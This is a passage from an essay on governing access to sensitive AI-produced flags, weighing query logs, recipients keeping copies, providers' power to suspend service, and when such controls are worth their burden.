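Keeping logs to prevent misuse creates its own risks. The flag's provider would record every taxpayer the tax office asked about and why, so the log would show whom the government suspects. The security service might find it nearly as useful as the flags. A lender's questions would reveal its customers and plans to a company that may also serve its rivals. The provider could reduce these risks by keeping logs for a limited time or having an independent body hold them, but an auditor needs enough detail to recognise an improper search.

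A recipient can also become dependent on its supplier. If the tax office keeps no copies of the flags, it may lose the evidence behind old decisions when it changes supplier, and a taxpayer who appeals may be unable to see what the inspector saw. The office should therefore be able to keep a copy of any flag it acts on, even though that copy could leak.

A provider could also abuse its power to close a service. If it can cut off a persecutor, it can also cut off a customer for publishing an unflattering test of its accuracy. The court that upheld the Pentagon's action against Anthropic treated a supplier's continuing influence over its product as a security risk, and hospitals and benefits offices have a milder form of the same concern. Notice, reasons and an appeal would protect ordinary customers with little loss of safety, as long as the provider could still suspend access immediately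 when someone was in danger.

For low-risk outputs, the burden of these controls will often outweigh the benefit. A retailer's forecast of umbrella sales doesn't need a log of its readers or a key that expires. A list of political donors is different, because a single leak would be irreversible and could send people to prison.
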